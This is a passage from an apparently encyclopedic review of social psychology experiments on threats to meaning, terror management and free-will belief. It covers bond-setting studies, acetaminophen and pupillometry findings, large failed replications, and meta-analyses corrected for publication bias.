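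In Proulx and Heine's version (Study 2), 52 students drank iced tea with a few drops of "Salin", which was described as a herbal extract that might improve memory but was just food colouring. One group read that Salin had no known side effects, and the other read that it often caused mild arousal or anxiety. While the students were listing as many car brands as they could remember, the experimenters switched places. Students who had read about the side effects, and so could blame the drink for any arousal or anxiety, set an average bond of about $320. The other group set an average of $460.

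Proulx and Heine inferred that unexplained arousal had led people to set higher bonds. They pointed out that the $320 was close to what unthreatened people had set in Studies 1a and 1b. But the experimenter was switched for everyone in Study 2. Without a group that read the warning and saw no switch, the experiment cannot rule out that expecting to feel anxious makes people more lenient for some other reason. Students who read the warning did rate themselves as more anxious, at 4.4 on a nine-point scale against 3.1 for the others.

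Randles, Heine and Santos used a better design in *The Common Pain of Surrealism and Death* (2013), where they tried to dull the response with acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol or paracetamol. Earlier research had linked the anterior cingulate cortex to physical pain, the distress of rejection and the detection of anomalies, and had suggested that acetaminophen could ease the distress of rejection. The two experiments were double-blind, according to NEJM Clinician, and participants took either 1,000 milligrams of the drug or a placebo half an hour before the threat.

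In the first experiment, 121 people wrote about either death or dental pain and then set a penalty for an imagined offender. In the second, 228 people watched a clip from either *The Simpsons* or David Lynch's *Rabbits*, a surreal film about a household of humanoid rabbits (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). They then judged people who had rioted in Vancouver after the city's ice hockey team lost the Stanley Cup. In both experiments, participants who had taken the placebo became more punitive after the threat, while those who had taken acetaminophen did not.

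Both experiments also gave each pill to unthreatened people, so they can separate the drug's effect on the response to a threat from its effect on punitiveness in general. They provide less evidence about which process the drug interrupted. In a critical blog post, *Existential Dread of Absurd Social Psychology Studies*, Neurocritic (2013) objected that the researchers had no mechanistic reason to choose acetaminophen over aspirin or ibuprofen and had simply followed an earlier study. A drug that blunted many kinds of emotional reaction could produce the same results. But some evidence suggests that acetaminophen's effects are narrower than that, or less reliable. In a University of British Columbia thesis, *Uncertainty, regret, and psychological pain*, Benjamin (2017) found no evidence that acetaminophen reduces people's responses to regret, which she had expected to resemble the distress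 of making an error.

A more direct approach is to measure arousal and see whether the most aroused people reaffirm most, but the measurement can interfere with the effect. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found the usual attitude change after students argued against their own views, but it disappeared when they recorded the students' skin conductance. They suspected that the students had blamed their tension on the equipment. Pupils widen slightly when a person is aroused, even if the light does not change, and an eye tracker avoids the problem by recording their size from a distance.

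Sleegers, Proulx and van Beest (2015), in *Extremism reduces conflict arousal and increases values affirmation*, used this method with the wrongly coloured playing cards of 1949. The cards made people's pupils widen. Participants who had reported extreme beliefs beforehand showed less widening, yet they affirmed an unrelated value more strongly. How strongly participants reaffirmed was unrelated to the change in their pupils. The researchers suggested that stating extreme beliefs quiets the brain's inhibition system and separately stimulates its approach system, which is compatible with McGregor's account. But the results fit poorly with the simpler claim that people reaffirm because a violation has aroused them.

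The same team later found a link between arousal and a different response, *hindsight bias*. In two experiments reported in *Pupillometry and Hindsight Bias*, Sleegers, Proulx and van Beest (2021) asked 44 and then 50 students factual questions about subjects on which people are often mistaken. Each student answered all the questions, then saw them again with the correct answers and tried to recall their original answers. Some of the recalled answers had moved towards the correct ones. A student who had guessed 30 when the answer was 40, for example, might remember guessing 35. Sleegers and colleagues treated this bias as a kind of reinterpretation because it makes the new fact seem less surprising.

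The students' pupils widened more when they learned that they had been wrong, and wider pupils were associated with more hindsight bias. In an analysis that allowed for the irregular spread of the data, this association was borderline in the first experiment, absent in the second, and statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two (p = 0.02). Pupils also widen with pleasant excitement, so the widening is not evidence that the arousal was unpleasant. The researchers did not test whether misremembering an answer brought relief.

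### When people can also change their minds

In most of these experiments, participants had nothing to revise in response to the threat, because they had not noticed the switched experimenter or could not read the nonsense words. The four experiments in Randles and colleagues' 2015 paper are more informative because some of them measured both the threatened attitude and an unrelated one. Together, the four experiments had 1,124 participants, far more than the earlier studies.

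The method came from research on cognitive dissonance. In the first experiment, 446 people recruited online read a dull technical advertisement for a tachistoscope. The researchers told some of them to write that it was very interesting. They asked the others to write the same thing as a favour, and reminded them that they had a choice. People usually feel the contradiction more when they have freely chosen to say something they do not believe.

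Many people refused to argue against their own views, especially when they had a choice. In an experiment on tuition fees, 19 per cent of students instructed to argue for an increase refused, compared with 45 per cent of those merely asked. Leaving out the refusers can distort the comparison, because it removes the people most opposed to higher fees mainly from the group that was asked. Including them is also a problem, because they never contradicted themselves. Randles and colleagues therefore reported the results both ways. Across the four experiments, dissonance increased reaffirmation or the search for patterns by an average d of 0.20 with everyone included, and 0.31 among those who complied. The researchers thought the true effect was closer to 0.31, but only the analysis that includes everyone preserves the random assignment.

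The students who freely argued for higher fees set a higher bond for the prostitute, and afterward they still came to support the fees more. In the online experiment, half of the participants set the bond before saying how interesting the advertisement really was, and the order made no reliable difference. This is a problem for fluid compensation, because if reaffirming an unrelated value relieves the unease, people who have just done so should have less need to change the attitude that caused it.

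It also conflicts with Steele and Liu's 1983 experiment, in which students who affirmed an unrelated value did not change their attitude to fees. Randles and colleagues suggested that writing about something one cherishes may be more soothing than punishing a stranger. If so, a value close to a person's sense of self may be a much better substitute than one that is merely available. They also suggested that reaffirmation may result from the unease without fully removing it.

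A frustrated person might set a higher bond out of bad temper rather than to affirm a value. Another of the four experiments tested this possibility by asking 224 students about their belief in God, which frustration seems unlikely to strengthen. The effect on belief was too small to distinguish from zero (d = 0.10), although it was somewhat larger among those who complied (d = 0.24). Bad temper could still explain some of the bond results, but it would not explain why Kafka's readers identified more closely with their country and language.

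The remaining experiment measured people's values both before and after the threat. First, 242 students in the Netherlands gave their views on policies that favour women, minorities and small countries. Some then chose to write an essay praising the dull advertisement, some watched *Rabbits*, and a control group did neither. Finally, everyone said how they felt about positive discrimination in general. Their earlier attitudes predicted this answer about twice as strongly after either threat as in the control group. Supporters had become more favourable and opponents less so, although the effect of the essay was only borderline when the analysis included people who had refused to write it.

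Proulx and Brenda Major reported a related result in 2013: exposure to anomalous playing cards strengthened liberal attitudes. These findings suggest that a threat strengthens whatever commitments a person already has, which counts against the idea that threats simply make people harsher or more conservative.

### What a higher bond leaves unmeasured

Several of the experiments used the same bond measure, so their results can be compared. The averages below include people who refused to write an essay.

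| Experiment | People recruited | Threat | Bond without threat | Bond after threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proulx and Heine, Study 1a | 81 | Switched experimenter | $333 | $473 |
| Proulx and Heine, Study 1a | 81 | Reminder of death | $333 | $528 |
| Proulx and Heine, Study 1b | 46 | Switched experimenter | $248 | $466 |
| Proulx and colleagues, Monty Python | 90 | Unexpected parody | $346 to $351 | $475 |
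| Randles and colleagues, online | 446 | Praising a dull text | $382 | $430 |
| Randles and colleagues, students | 212 | Arguing for higher fees | $411 | $504 |

The average bond set by unthreatened people ranged from $248 to $411 across the experiments, a wider gap than most of the threats produced. Some variation is expected because the experiments used different people in different years. But individuals also disagreed widely about the right amount, so in groups of about 25, chance could easily make an average $40 or $50 too high or too low. The largest difference between threatened and unthreatened groups, in Study 1b, is due in large part to an unusually lenient control group. The two largest experiments found the smallest differences, although they also used a different kind of threat.

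Most of the participants were students at North American universities, except for the beach visitors, the online sample and the Dutch students. In their 2010 paper, Proulx and colleagues said it was unclear whether people in other cultures respond in the same way. The experimenters also measured responses within a single session, usually minutes after the threat and often after a filler task. They did not check whether the participants still felt more punitive the next day.

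A higher bond shows that a group has become more punitive towards a prostitute. To interpret this as reaffirming a moral value, we must also assume that the participants already disapproved of prostitution, and the experimenters did not ask them. Even if the participants did disapprove, the bond does not measure the belief or value that was threatened.

The question hardly arises for most of these experiments, because the threatened expectation supported no value. For example, people's concern for others doesn't depend on an experimenter remaining the same person. In the experiments on tuition fees and the dull advertisement, the researchers did measure the threatened attitude, and it changed. But these were minor opinions, and the researchers did not measure any deeper value that might have depended on them.

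Proulx and Heine expected reaffirmation to be mainly a short-term response, or one that people make when they are unaware of the threat. Over longer periods, they expected people mostly to revise their beliefs or reinterpret their experience. The laboratory evidence therefore concerns what people do in the first few minutes, when they have little chance to do either. To learn what happens to a value when people lose a belief that supports it, researchers would have to challenge such a belief, measure both the belief and the value before and after, and test the same people again weeks or months later.

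## Replications and meta-analyses of the laboratory findings

Many of the experiments on reaffirmation had about 30 people or fewer in each group. Since 2016, researchers have repeated several well-known experiments on threat with hundreds or thousands of participants, usually after preregistering their plans. Others have pooled the older results and tried to correct for publication bias. In most of the large replications, threats had little or no effect on people's values, and psychologists disagree about how much of the original literature is still credible.

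### Statistical power

*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. It depends mainly on the effect size and the number of participants. Suppose that a threat makes people more punitive, with a d of 0.2, and that an experimenter tests this with 28 people in each of two groups. That is about the average group size in past experiments on mortality salience, according to *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

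With groups this small, chance alone will often produce a difference larger than the real one. A result is significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is above 0.53. This will happen only about 12 per cent of the time, and the observed effect will then be more than two and a half times its true size.

If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see a series of experiments that all found a sizeable effect. They would see much the same thing if there were no effect, because about 5 per cent of experiments would succeed by chance, although researchers would have to run more of them. A long list of small positive studies is therefore weak evidence that an effect exists, and even weaker evidence of its size. With 200 people in each group, an experiment has about a 52 per cent chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.2. To raise that chance, known as power,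 to the 80 per cent that many psychologists treat as a minimum, the experimenter would need almost 400 per group.

### Reminders of death and worldview defence

The Many Labs 4 project repeated an experiment that Jeff Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994. Greenberg's American participants thought about either their own death or a neutral subject (watching television), then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly.

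Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, who worked on the replication, wanted to test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. They recruited 21 American laboratories and randomly assigned about half to follow a procedure that the team had developed with several of the original authors and other experts. The rest learned which study to repeat but designed their own version without expert advice. The effect did not appear in either group, so the project could not show whether expertise helps.

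The main analysis, published in 2022, covered about 1,550 people in 17 laboratories. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Hedges' g is d with a small correction for small samples. The result is compatible with no effect or a very small one, but not with the moderate or large effects that psychologists had come to expect.

Terror management researchers Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski disputed the analysis in 2020, arguing that the registered plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Other choices were also open to dispute. The original authors thought the effect might appear only in white participants born in the United States, or only in those who also identified strongly with American culture. Klein and colleagues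 had also discarded data that some laboratories collected before the plan was registered.

In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues tested whether such choices mattered by analysing the data in 45 ways. For each analysis they calculated a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data favoured no effect in 43 analyses. The other two used less than half of the data and favoured an effect by only 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

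The estimated effect rose from 0.08 to 0.18 as Chatard and colleagues' preferred selection criteria became stricter. But the strictest criteria kept only 225 people, about a tenth of the total, and the effect among them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.49. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with an effect among strongly patriotic Americans, but provides little evidence of one.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported five more failures, with 897 US residents in total. The studies were meant to extend the theory, for example by comparing death with the loss of all one's friends and family, rather than to test whether mortality salience replicates. Each included a standard death reminder as a starting point. None was preregistered.

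Two of the replications used the same bond measure as the experiments on meaning maintenance. In the first, people who had written about death set an average bond of $383, compared with $328 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second, the death group set an average bond of $244, compared with $321 for the control group. In Proulx and Heine's experiment, the same kind of reminder of death had raised the average by $195.

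Treger and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of prostitution, which Proulx and Heine had not done. Those who were more tolerant of it set lower bonds, so the measure seems to reflect a moral attitude. If the death reminder had led people to reaffirm that attitude, it should have raised the bonds set by those who disapproved most, but it did not do so reliably. These two studies had only about 50 people in the death condition, too few to rule out a small effect.

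In all five studies, participants rated the writer of an essay critical of the United States. Across 651 ratings, the average effect of thinking about death was close to zero. In one study the effect was significant but opposite to the prediction, as participants who had thought about death rated the writer more favorably.

Smaller replications have also failed. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad report a preregistered attempt in Norway that began with a laboratory experiment on patriotism with 101 people. A large 2015 project that repeated psychology experiments included one on death and adults' attachment to their parents, which FORRT's *Terror management and adults' attachment to their parents* lists as a failed replication.

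### Reminders of death and thoughts of death

One large replication did succeed, but it measured what people were thinking about rather than what they valued. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a 2012 experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes, with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. Half of the students did the original task, in which they made five words from a set of letters and the researchers counted how many had to do with death. The other half completed word fragments, a more common task that Proulx and Heine used in their Study 1b.

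Trafimow and Hughes found that people who did the task immediately after writing about death produced 0.36 more death-related words than everyone else. In the replication, the difference was only 0.08 words, though still statistically significant. The other task gave a somewhat clearer result. Of the six words that could be completed in a death-related way, students who wrote about death completed 0.17 more that way than students who wrote about dental pain.

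This does not show worldview defence, because Rife and colleagues tested whether a reminder of death brings death to mind, but not whether thoughts of death then make people defend their culture. Their result may simply be *priming*, in which writing about almost any subject makes related words come to mind more easily. For example, someone who has just written about cooking would probably think of "kettle" sooner than someone who has not.

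The success also creates a problem for the theory. Researchers usually wait before measuring worldview defence so that suppressed thoughts of death can return, but Rife and colleagues found fewer death-related words after a delay. They suggest trying experiments without the delay, and add that the usual reminders of death may be too weak to change how people treat their worldview. Either the delay or weak reminders could explain why the replications failed, but not why many of the original experiments succeeded with the same reminders and the same delay.

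### Loss of control and self-contradiction

Replications of studies that used other threats have raised similar doubts. In 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues asked people to recall a pleasant recent event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. Those who recalled an uncontrollable event reported more belief in a God who controls events in the world. The experiment became a standard demonstration of compensatory control theory, although it had only about nine people in each group.

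Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.55, and those who recalled a controllable one averaged 2.76. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20 respectively. Bayes factors favoured no effect by about 5 to 1 in the Netherlands and 11 to 1 in the United States.

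The memories did not make people feel less in control of their lives, so the experiment may not have threatened anyone. Many of the remembered events were mildly pleasant, such as a neighbour quietly paying the bill at a restaurant. Kay and colleagues had argued that believing in a controlling God restores the feeling of control, which could hide the loss from later measurements. But belief in God did not increase in the replication, so there was no sign that it had restored that feeling.

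Because the threat was weak, we can conclude less about the theory from the replication. But this doesn't make the original result more credible, since the original study used the same instructions. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder had already run seven experiments with various methods of reducing people's sense of control, and found no good evidence that the methods worked. Hoogeveen and colleagues did find that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but they didn't find this pattern among the Dutch participants. The American correlation fits the theory, but it could also arise because people who think God controls events conclude that they don't control them.

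The largest replication tested the prediction from cognitive dissonance theory that people who choose to write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more than people who are told to write one. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the study in 39 laboratories with a design similar to Croyle and Cooper's from 1983. With 4,898 participants, it was the largest dissonance study so far (Sleegers, 2024, *When Replication Fails*).

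People who had little choice about arguing against their own view changed their opinions about as much as people who had a lot of choice. People who argued against their own view did change their opinions more than people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing against oneself may be uncomfortable with or without a choice. Or people who have to think of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing, which would require no discomfort.

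The result also affects the experiments by Randles and colleagues, which had seemed to be among the strongest evidence for meaning maintenance because they were large. Three of them compared people who had a choice with people who did not, and treated the difference as a threat to meaning. If choice does not create dissonance, it is unclear why people with a choice set higher bonds, though the uneven refusals may be part of the reason.

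The table sets these results beside earlier ones.

| Threat and outcome | Earlier study | Earlier result | Result in the newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of death, preference for a pro-American writer | Greenberg and colleagues, 1994 | Stronger preference | g = 0.07, not significant |
| Reminder of death, bond for a prostitute | Proulx and Heine, 2008 | Increase of $195 | Increase of $55 and decrease of $77, neither significant |
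| Reminder of death, death-related words | Trafimow and Hughes, 2012 | 0.36 more words | 0.08 more words |
| Loss of control, belief in a controlling God | Kay and colleagues, 2008 | Stronger belief | No effect in either country |
| Choosing to argue against one's own view, change of opinion | Croyle and Cooper, 1983 | More change with a choice | No significant difference |

### Meta-analyses of mortality salience

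A meta-analysis can cover a whole literature, unlike a replication, which tests one procedure. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on mortality salience and found an average effect equivalent to a d of about 0.75. Later researchers tried to correct such averages for publication bias.

*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a narrower claim, that thinking about death makes people follow whichever social norm they were just reminded of. The average effect size across 64 results was g = 0.34. After different corrections for publication bias and selective analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

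Chen and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of between 643 and 825 studies. Chen's co-authors included Steven Heine, who helped create the meaning maintenance model. His model and terror management theory offer competing explanations of why death reminders affect people, but his own experiments used those reminders as a standard of comparison, so he had reasons to hope for either result. In 2019, he and three colleagues had presented an early version, *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, in which they concluded that the effect was real but much smaller than psychologists had thought.

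The full analysis used several methods because each makes different assumptions about how results go missing. Four of them illustrate how much the answers differed.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | Estimates how many non-significant results are missing and adjusts the average | g = 0.36 |
| PET-PEESE | Compares small and large studies to predict the result of a study with no sampling error | g of about −0.11 |
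| p-curve | Checks whether significant results include more very low p-values than chance would produce | Some real effects, with average power of 25 per cent |
| z-curve | Models the strength of the significant results to estimate power | Power of 19 per cent for significant results, 8 per cent for all studies |

The methods were bound to disagree somewhat because they do not all estimate the same quantity. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) explains that PET-PEESE estimates the average effect in all studies, while the p-curve uses only the significant ones, where larger effects are more common. But this difference cannot easily explain why two methods that are both meant to estimate the overall average gave 0.36 and −0.11.

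Chen and colleagues concluded that at least some of the studies had found real effects, but that most had too little power and many individual findings were probably false. They also thought the true effects varied greatly, with 95 per cent of them between −1.05 and 1.77 according to the selection model. If so, a reminder of death would make people far more defensive in some experiments and far less defensive in others. For future replications, they recommended assuming a correlation of 0.18 (equivalent to the g of 0.36), using about 200 people per group and following expert advice closely.

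### Schimmack's reading of the same data

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped to develop the z-curve, reached a much harsher conclusion in *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on his blog Replication Index. He focused on the estimate that only 8 per cent of all the studies, published or not, would produce a significant result, with a confidence interval of 5 to 17 per cent. If reminders of death had no effect, 5 per cent of studies would still be significant by chance. The data therefore cannot rule out that every significant result in the literature is a false positive, a point that *An Average Power Primer* (2026) also makes.

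It is striking that more than 800 studies can't exclude this possibility, but that isn't evidence that all the results are false. Schimmack found that another explanation fitted about equally well, in which nearly all the studies had the same low power of about 12 per cent. An experiment with 28 people per group and a true d of 0.2 has that power. The literature could therefore consist largely of underpowered studies of a small but real effect.

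Schimmack also disputed the claim that the true effects vary enormously. He found no clear evidence that they varied at all, apart from 15 studies with extremely strong results. Those results are too strong to be flukes, but he noted that they could come from calculation errors or fraud rather than real effects. Chen and colleagues had suggested that studies published after psychologists began to reform their methods in 2011 were more convincing. Schimmack looked at studies published after 2015 and still could not rule out that all of their significant results were false positives.

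In a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack argued that much of the conflict between methods came from a coding mistake. Researchers often report the comparison of two groups as either a t-value or an F-value, which is the square of t. According to Schimmack, Chen and colleagues had entered F-values as if they were t-values when calculating effect sizes, though not in the data for the z-curve. In an experiment with 28 people per group and a t of 3, entering the F of 9 as t would turn a d of 0.8 into 2.4.

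Using the z-curve data, Schimmack estimated the average effect at 0.12 with his own method and 0.17 with the selection model. PET-PEESE gave an estimate near zero instead of a negative one, and most of the variation between studies disappeared. This reanalysis comes from one critic with a stake in one of the methods, but it does explain why the original results showed an implausibly wide range of effects and why the methods disagreed sharply when applied to supposedly the same evidence. If he is right about the coding, the figure of 0.36 is about twice as large as it should be.

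The confidence interval in Many Labs 4 has an upper limit of 0.17, so the result is compatible with Schimmack's corrected averages but not with a g of 0.36. The comparison is imperfect, because the replication used a single outcome and the meta-analysis combined hundreds of different ones. Still, an average effect between zero and 0.2 fits both kinds of evidence better than a larger one.

A new experiment with 200 people per group would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, but only a 40 per cent chance for an effect of 0.17 and 22 per cent for 0.12. A researcher who followed the advice of Chen and colleagues could miss a real effect and add another ambiguous result to the literature.

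### Explanations for the failed replications

Defenders of the original findings have suggested several reasons why replications might fail even if the effects are real. One is that participants did not take the task seriously. Four of the five studies by Treger and colleagues used people recruited online for small payments, who might rush through a question about death or treat it as an intellectual exercise. But participants in the fifth study were mostly in a laboratory, as were those in the first Norwegian experiment, and the predicted effect appeared in neither. Writing about death also brought death-related words to mind for students in the study by Rife and colleagues, even though they took part online without supervision.

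People in the experiment on control clearly followed the instructions, because they rated the uncontrollable events as far less controllable than the others (the American averages were 2.3 and 5.9 out of 7). The results stayed the same when Hoogeveen and colleagues excluded the 70 people who could not think of a suitable event. Low engagement may have weakened some of the effects, but it does not explain the whole series of failed replications well.

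Another explanation is that conditions had changed since the original studies. Many Labs 4 collected its data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election. At least one of the original authors said beforehand that they would not run the study then, presumably because praise and criticism of the United States might have meant something different. Rife and colleagues worked during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when all participants may already have been thinking about death.

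The election could have affected every American laboratory, so comparing them with each other cannot show whether it did. It is less likely to explain the failure in Norway or the results for bonds, which have little to do with patriotism. If worldview defence depends on the political mood, it is less general than terror management theorists claim. They have used it to explain behaviour in many countries and over several decades.

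A third possibility is that the effect depends on the experimenters' expertise. Chen and colleagues noted that the effect in Many Labs 4 was slightly larger at the laboratories that had followed expert advice. Hoogeveen and colleagues' reanalysis gives this explanation little support, because the laboratories' results differed no more than chance would predict and the larger estimates came from small subsets of the data with wide margins of error. Klein and colleagues also argued that competent psychologists should be able to repeat an experiment from its published description. If only a few experts can produce an effect and they cannot tell others how, the effect is very hard to distinguish from the influence of their own expectations.

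The effects may also occur only under particular conditions that nobody has yet identified. This is difficult to refute, since no replication can cover every condition. Treger and colleagues looked for such conditions by testing whether self-esteem, religiosity, political views and patriotism changed how people responded to reminders of death. Some combinations gave significant results in the direction the theory predicts, but only in some of the studies, and the researchers warned that so many tests were bound to produce a few false positives.

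To show that a condition matters, researchers would have to specify it in advance and test it with a large sample. Testing each step separately would also help. Stollberg, Klackl and Jonas (2024) set out to do this in *Empirical test of a general process model of threat and defense* by examining the emotions and motives behind both early and late reactions to a threat. If researchers measure only the final outcome, a null result could mean that the threat caused no anxiety, or that it did and people dealt with it in some other way.

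The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* responds to the dissonance replication with research from outside the laboratory, on military conscription, hazing in student fraternities and a group whose prophecy failed. People in such situations give up far more than a few minutes of their time, so they may respond strongly even if the laboratory result is weak. Strong responses in these cases would not, however, make the laboratory experiments any more reliable.

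### What this means for the meaning maintenance experiments

None of the replications described here used a switched experimenter, a story by Kafka or the task with letter strings. The failed replications of other experiments are only indirect evidence against the findings from these methods, but they make those findings less credible because the original experiments had the same weaknesses. In Proulx and Heine's Study 1b, with 46 students in two groups, the difference in bonds had to exceed a d of about 0.59 to be significant, so a small effect could have reached significance only if chance had inflated the observed difference.

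The failed replications also weaken one of the main arguments for the model. Proulx and Heine concluded that people respond in the same way to a switched experimenter and a reminder of death, but they assumed that the effect of the reminder was already well established. If the reminder has little or no effect on bonds, as the results of Treger and colleagues suggest, then something else must explain why the bonds were similar after the two threats. Chance may have raised the bonds in both groups, or lowered them in the control group they shared.

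The experiments on acetaminophen are even more vulnerable. To show that the pill removes the effect of a threat, researchers must compare that effect with and without the pill, which takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect alone. For a d of 0.2, 80 per cent power requires more than 3,000 participants, but Randles, Heine and Santos had 121 in one experiment and 228 in the other.

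The best estimate from researchers who favour the model is probably the average d of 0.20 from Randles and colleagues' 2015 experiments. This average is much smaller than the effects in the earlier experiments, and it depends partly on the doubtful assumption that having a choice creates dissonance. If switching the experimenter has an effect of about this size, a convincing replication would need nearly 800 people, almost 400 of whom would experience the switch.

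## Experiments that challenge belief in free will, the soul or God

Some experiments challenge a belief that people give as a reason for their values, such as belief in free will, the soul or God, so they test value rescue more directly than experiments that remind people of death.

Most of this research concerns free will, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as the kind of control people need to be responsible for their actions. If nobody has such control, it may seem pointless to resist temptation or to blame anyone for giving in to it. In *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe the fear that widespread doubt about free will would undermine morality.

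### Reading against free will, then cheating

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) gave 30 students one of two passages from a book by the Nobel laureate Francis Crick. One group read that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognise this. The other group's passage did not mention free will. The students then solved 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenter told them that, because of a programming fault, each answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly.

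Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. They also reported less belief in free will, which statistically accounted for the difference in cheating. But doing nothing counted as cheating, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest.

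A second experiment, with 122 students, used a task in which cheating took some effort. Students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which supported free will, denied it or concerned neutral subjects such as sugar cane. They then answered 15 difficult test questions, marked their own answers, shredded the answer sheets and took a dollar for each correct answer. In two further groups, the experimenter marked the answers.

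Students who had read statements against free will and marked their own work took more money than the other four groups (p = 0.01). In the corrected statistics, however, the comparison of all five groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). The researchers could count only the total each small group of students had taken, so they could not tell whether many students had cheated or only one or two. Reading statements in favour of free will strengthened students' belief in it but did not reduce the amount they took. However, the neutral group seems to have taken about what it had earned, so there was little cheating to prevent.

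Vohs and Schooler measured how the students behaved but did not ask whether they thought cheating was wrong. A change in values is therefore only one explanation for the change in behaviour. Someone who doubts free will might value honesty as much as before but feel that she has an excuse.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The psychologist Rolf Zwaan reported an early failure to replicate the first experiment. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (2013), his participants cheated slightly less after reading a text that argued against free will (4.5 times, compared with 6.0), a difference that chance could explain. He also found almost no correlation between belief in free will and cheating, whereas Vohs and Schooler had found a strong one.

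Larger studies followed. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating* (2020), ran five studies with about 2,500 people, four of them preregistered. They described their efforts as largely unsuccessful. The texts meant to weaken belief in free will did not reliably do so, and the link between the belief and cheating was inconsistent. Monroe, Brady and Malle, in *Not the free will worth looking for* (2016), found in four studies that threatening belief in free will had no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

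One defence of the original result was that an earlier replication had used arguments that were hard to follow and an unreliable measure of belief. *Many Labs 5* tested this explanation with 621 participants, some in a close replication and others in a revised version meant to fix both problems. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* lists both versions as failed replications.

### How far the belief moves, and whether behaviour follows

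If a text doesn't weaken belief in free will, we should not expect it to change behaviour by that route. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It examined whether the manipulations weakened the belief and whether behaviour changed as a result. Schooler, who had a stake in the original finding, co-wrote the paper.

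Texts, statements and videos against free will reduced belief in it only slightly, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger in published experiments than in unpublished ones (0.51 compared with 0.23), but publication bias could not explain all of it. The passage by Crick, which researchers have used most often, had an effect of only 0.17. Combining a text with a series of statements produced a difference of 0.79, but these experiments compared people who read material against free will with people who read material in favour of it, which widens the gap. The effect was also larger when participants had to summarise or rewrite the arguments straight away.

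The uncorrected estimate was a 0.33 standard deviation increase in antisocial behaviour, which included cheating, prejudice and blaming victims. Most of this increase came from small studies, and larger ones tended to show no effect. Correcting for this pattern reduced the estimate to zero. The eight experiments on cheating gave an average effect of 0.39 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.91), which also fell to zero after correction.

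Many of the texts failed to change the belief, but this does not seem to explain why behaviour failed to change. Genschow and colleagues found that the uncorrected effect on antisocial behaviour was no larger in the experiments that did change the belief (0.30) than in the rest (0.37).

This evidence counts strongly against the large effect reported in 2008, but less strongly against a small one. The corrections relied on PET-PEESE, which can overcorrect, and the researchers reported any estimate that it pushed past zero as zero. Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose losing one standard deviation of belief in free will made people cheat half a standard deviation more, which is roughly what the correlations in the original study suggest. A text that lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then raise cheating by about 0.15 standard deviations.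 An experiment would need around 700 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, but the average group in the meta-analysis had fewer than 100.

Another explanation for the missing effect, from Genschow and colleagues, is that some people have strong convictions about cheating that do not depend on their views about free will. This fits a study of professional judges, in which reading a text against free will changed the judges' belief in it but not their judgements.

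People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour retributive punishment, which aims to give offenders what they deserve. But they also tend to be more religious and more conservative, either of which might explain their views on punishment. So we can't infer from this correlation what would happen if they stopped believing in free will.

### Whether perfect prediction would remove free will

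Other researchers have asked people to imagine evidence against free will instead of trying to persuade them that it doesn't exist. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, described future brain scanners that could predict every decision before the person was aware of making it. Most participants thought that people would still have free will and be responsible for their actions, unless scientists could also manipulate their decisions. Responses were similar when the story emphasised that the mind is physical, and when mind readers made the predictions instead of scanners.

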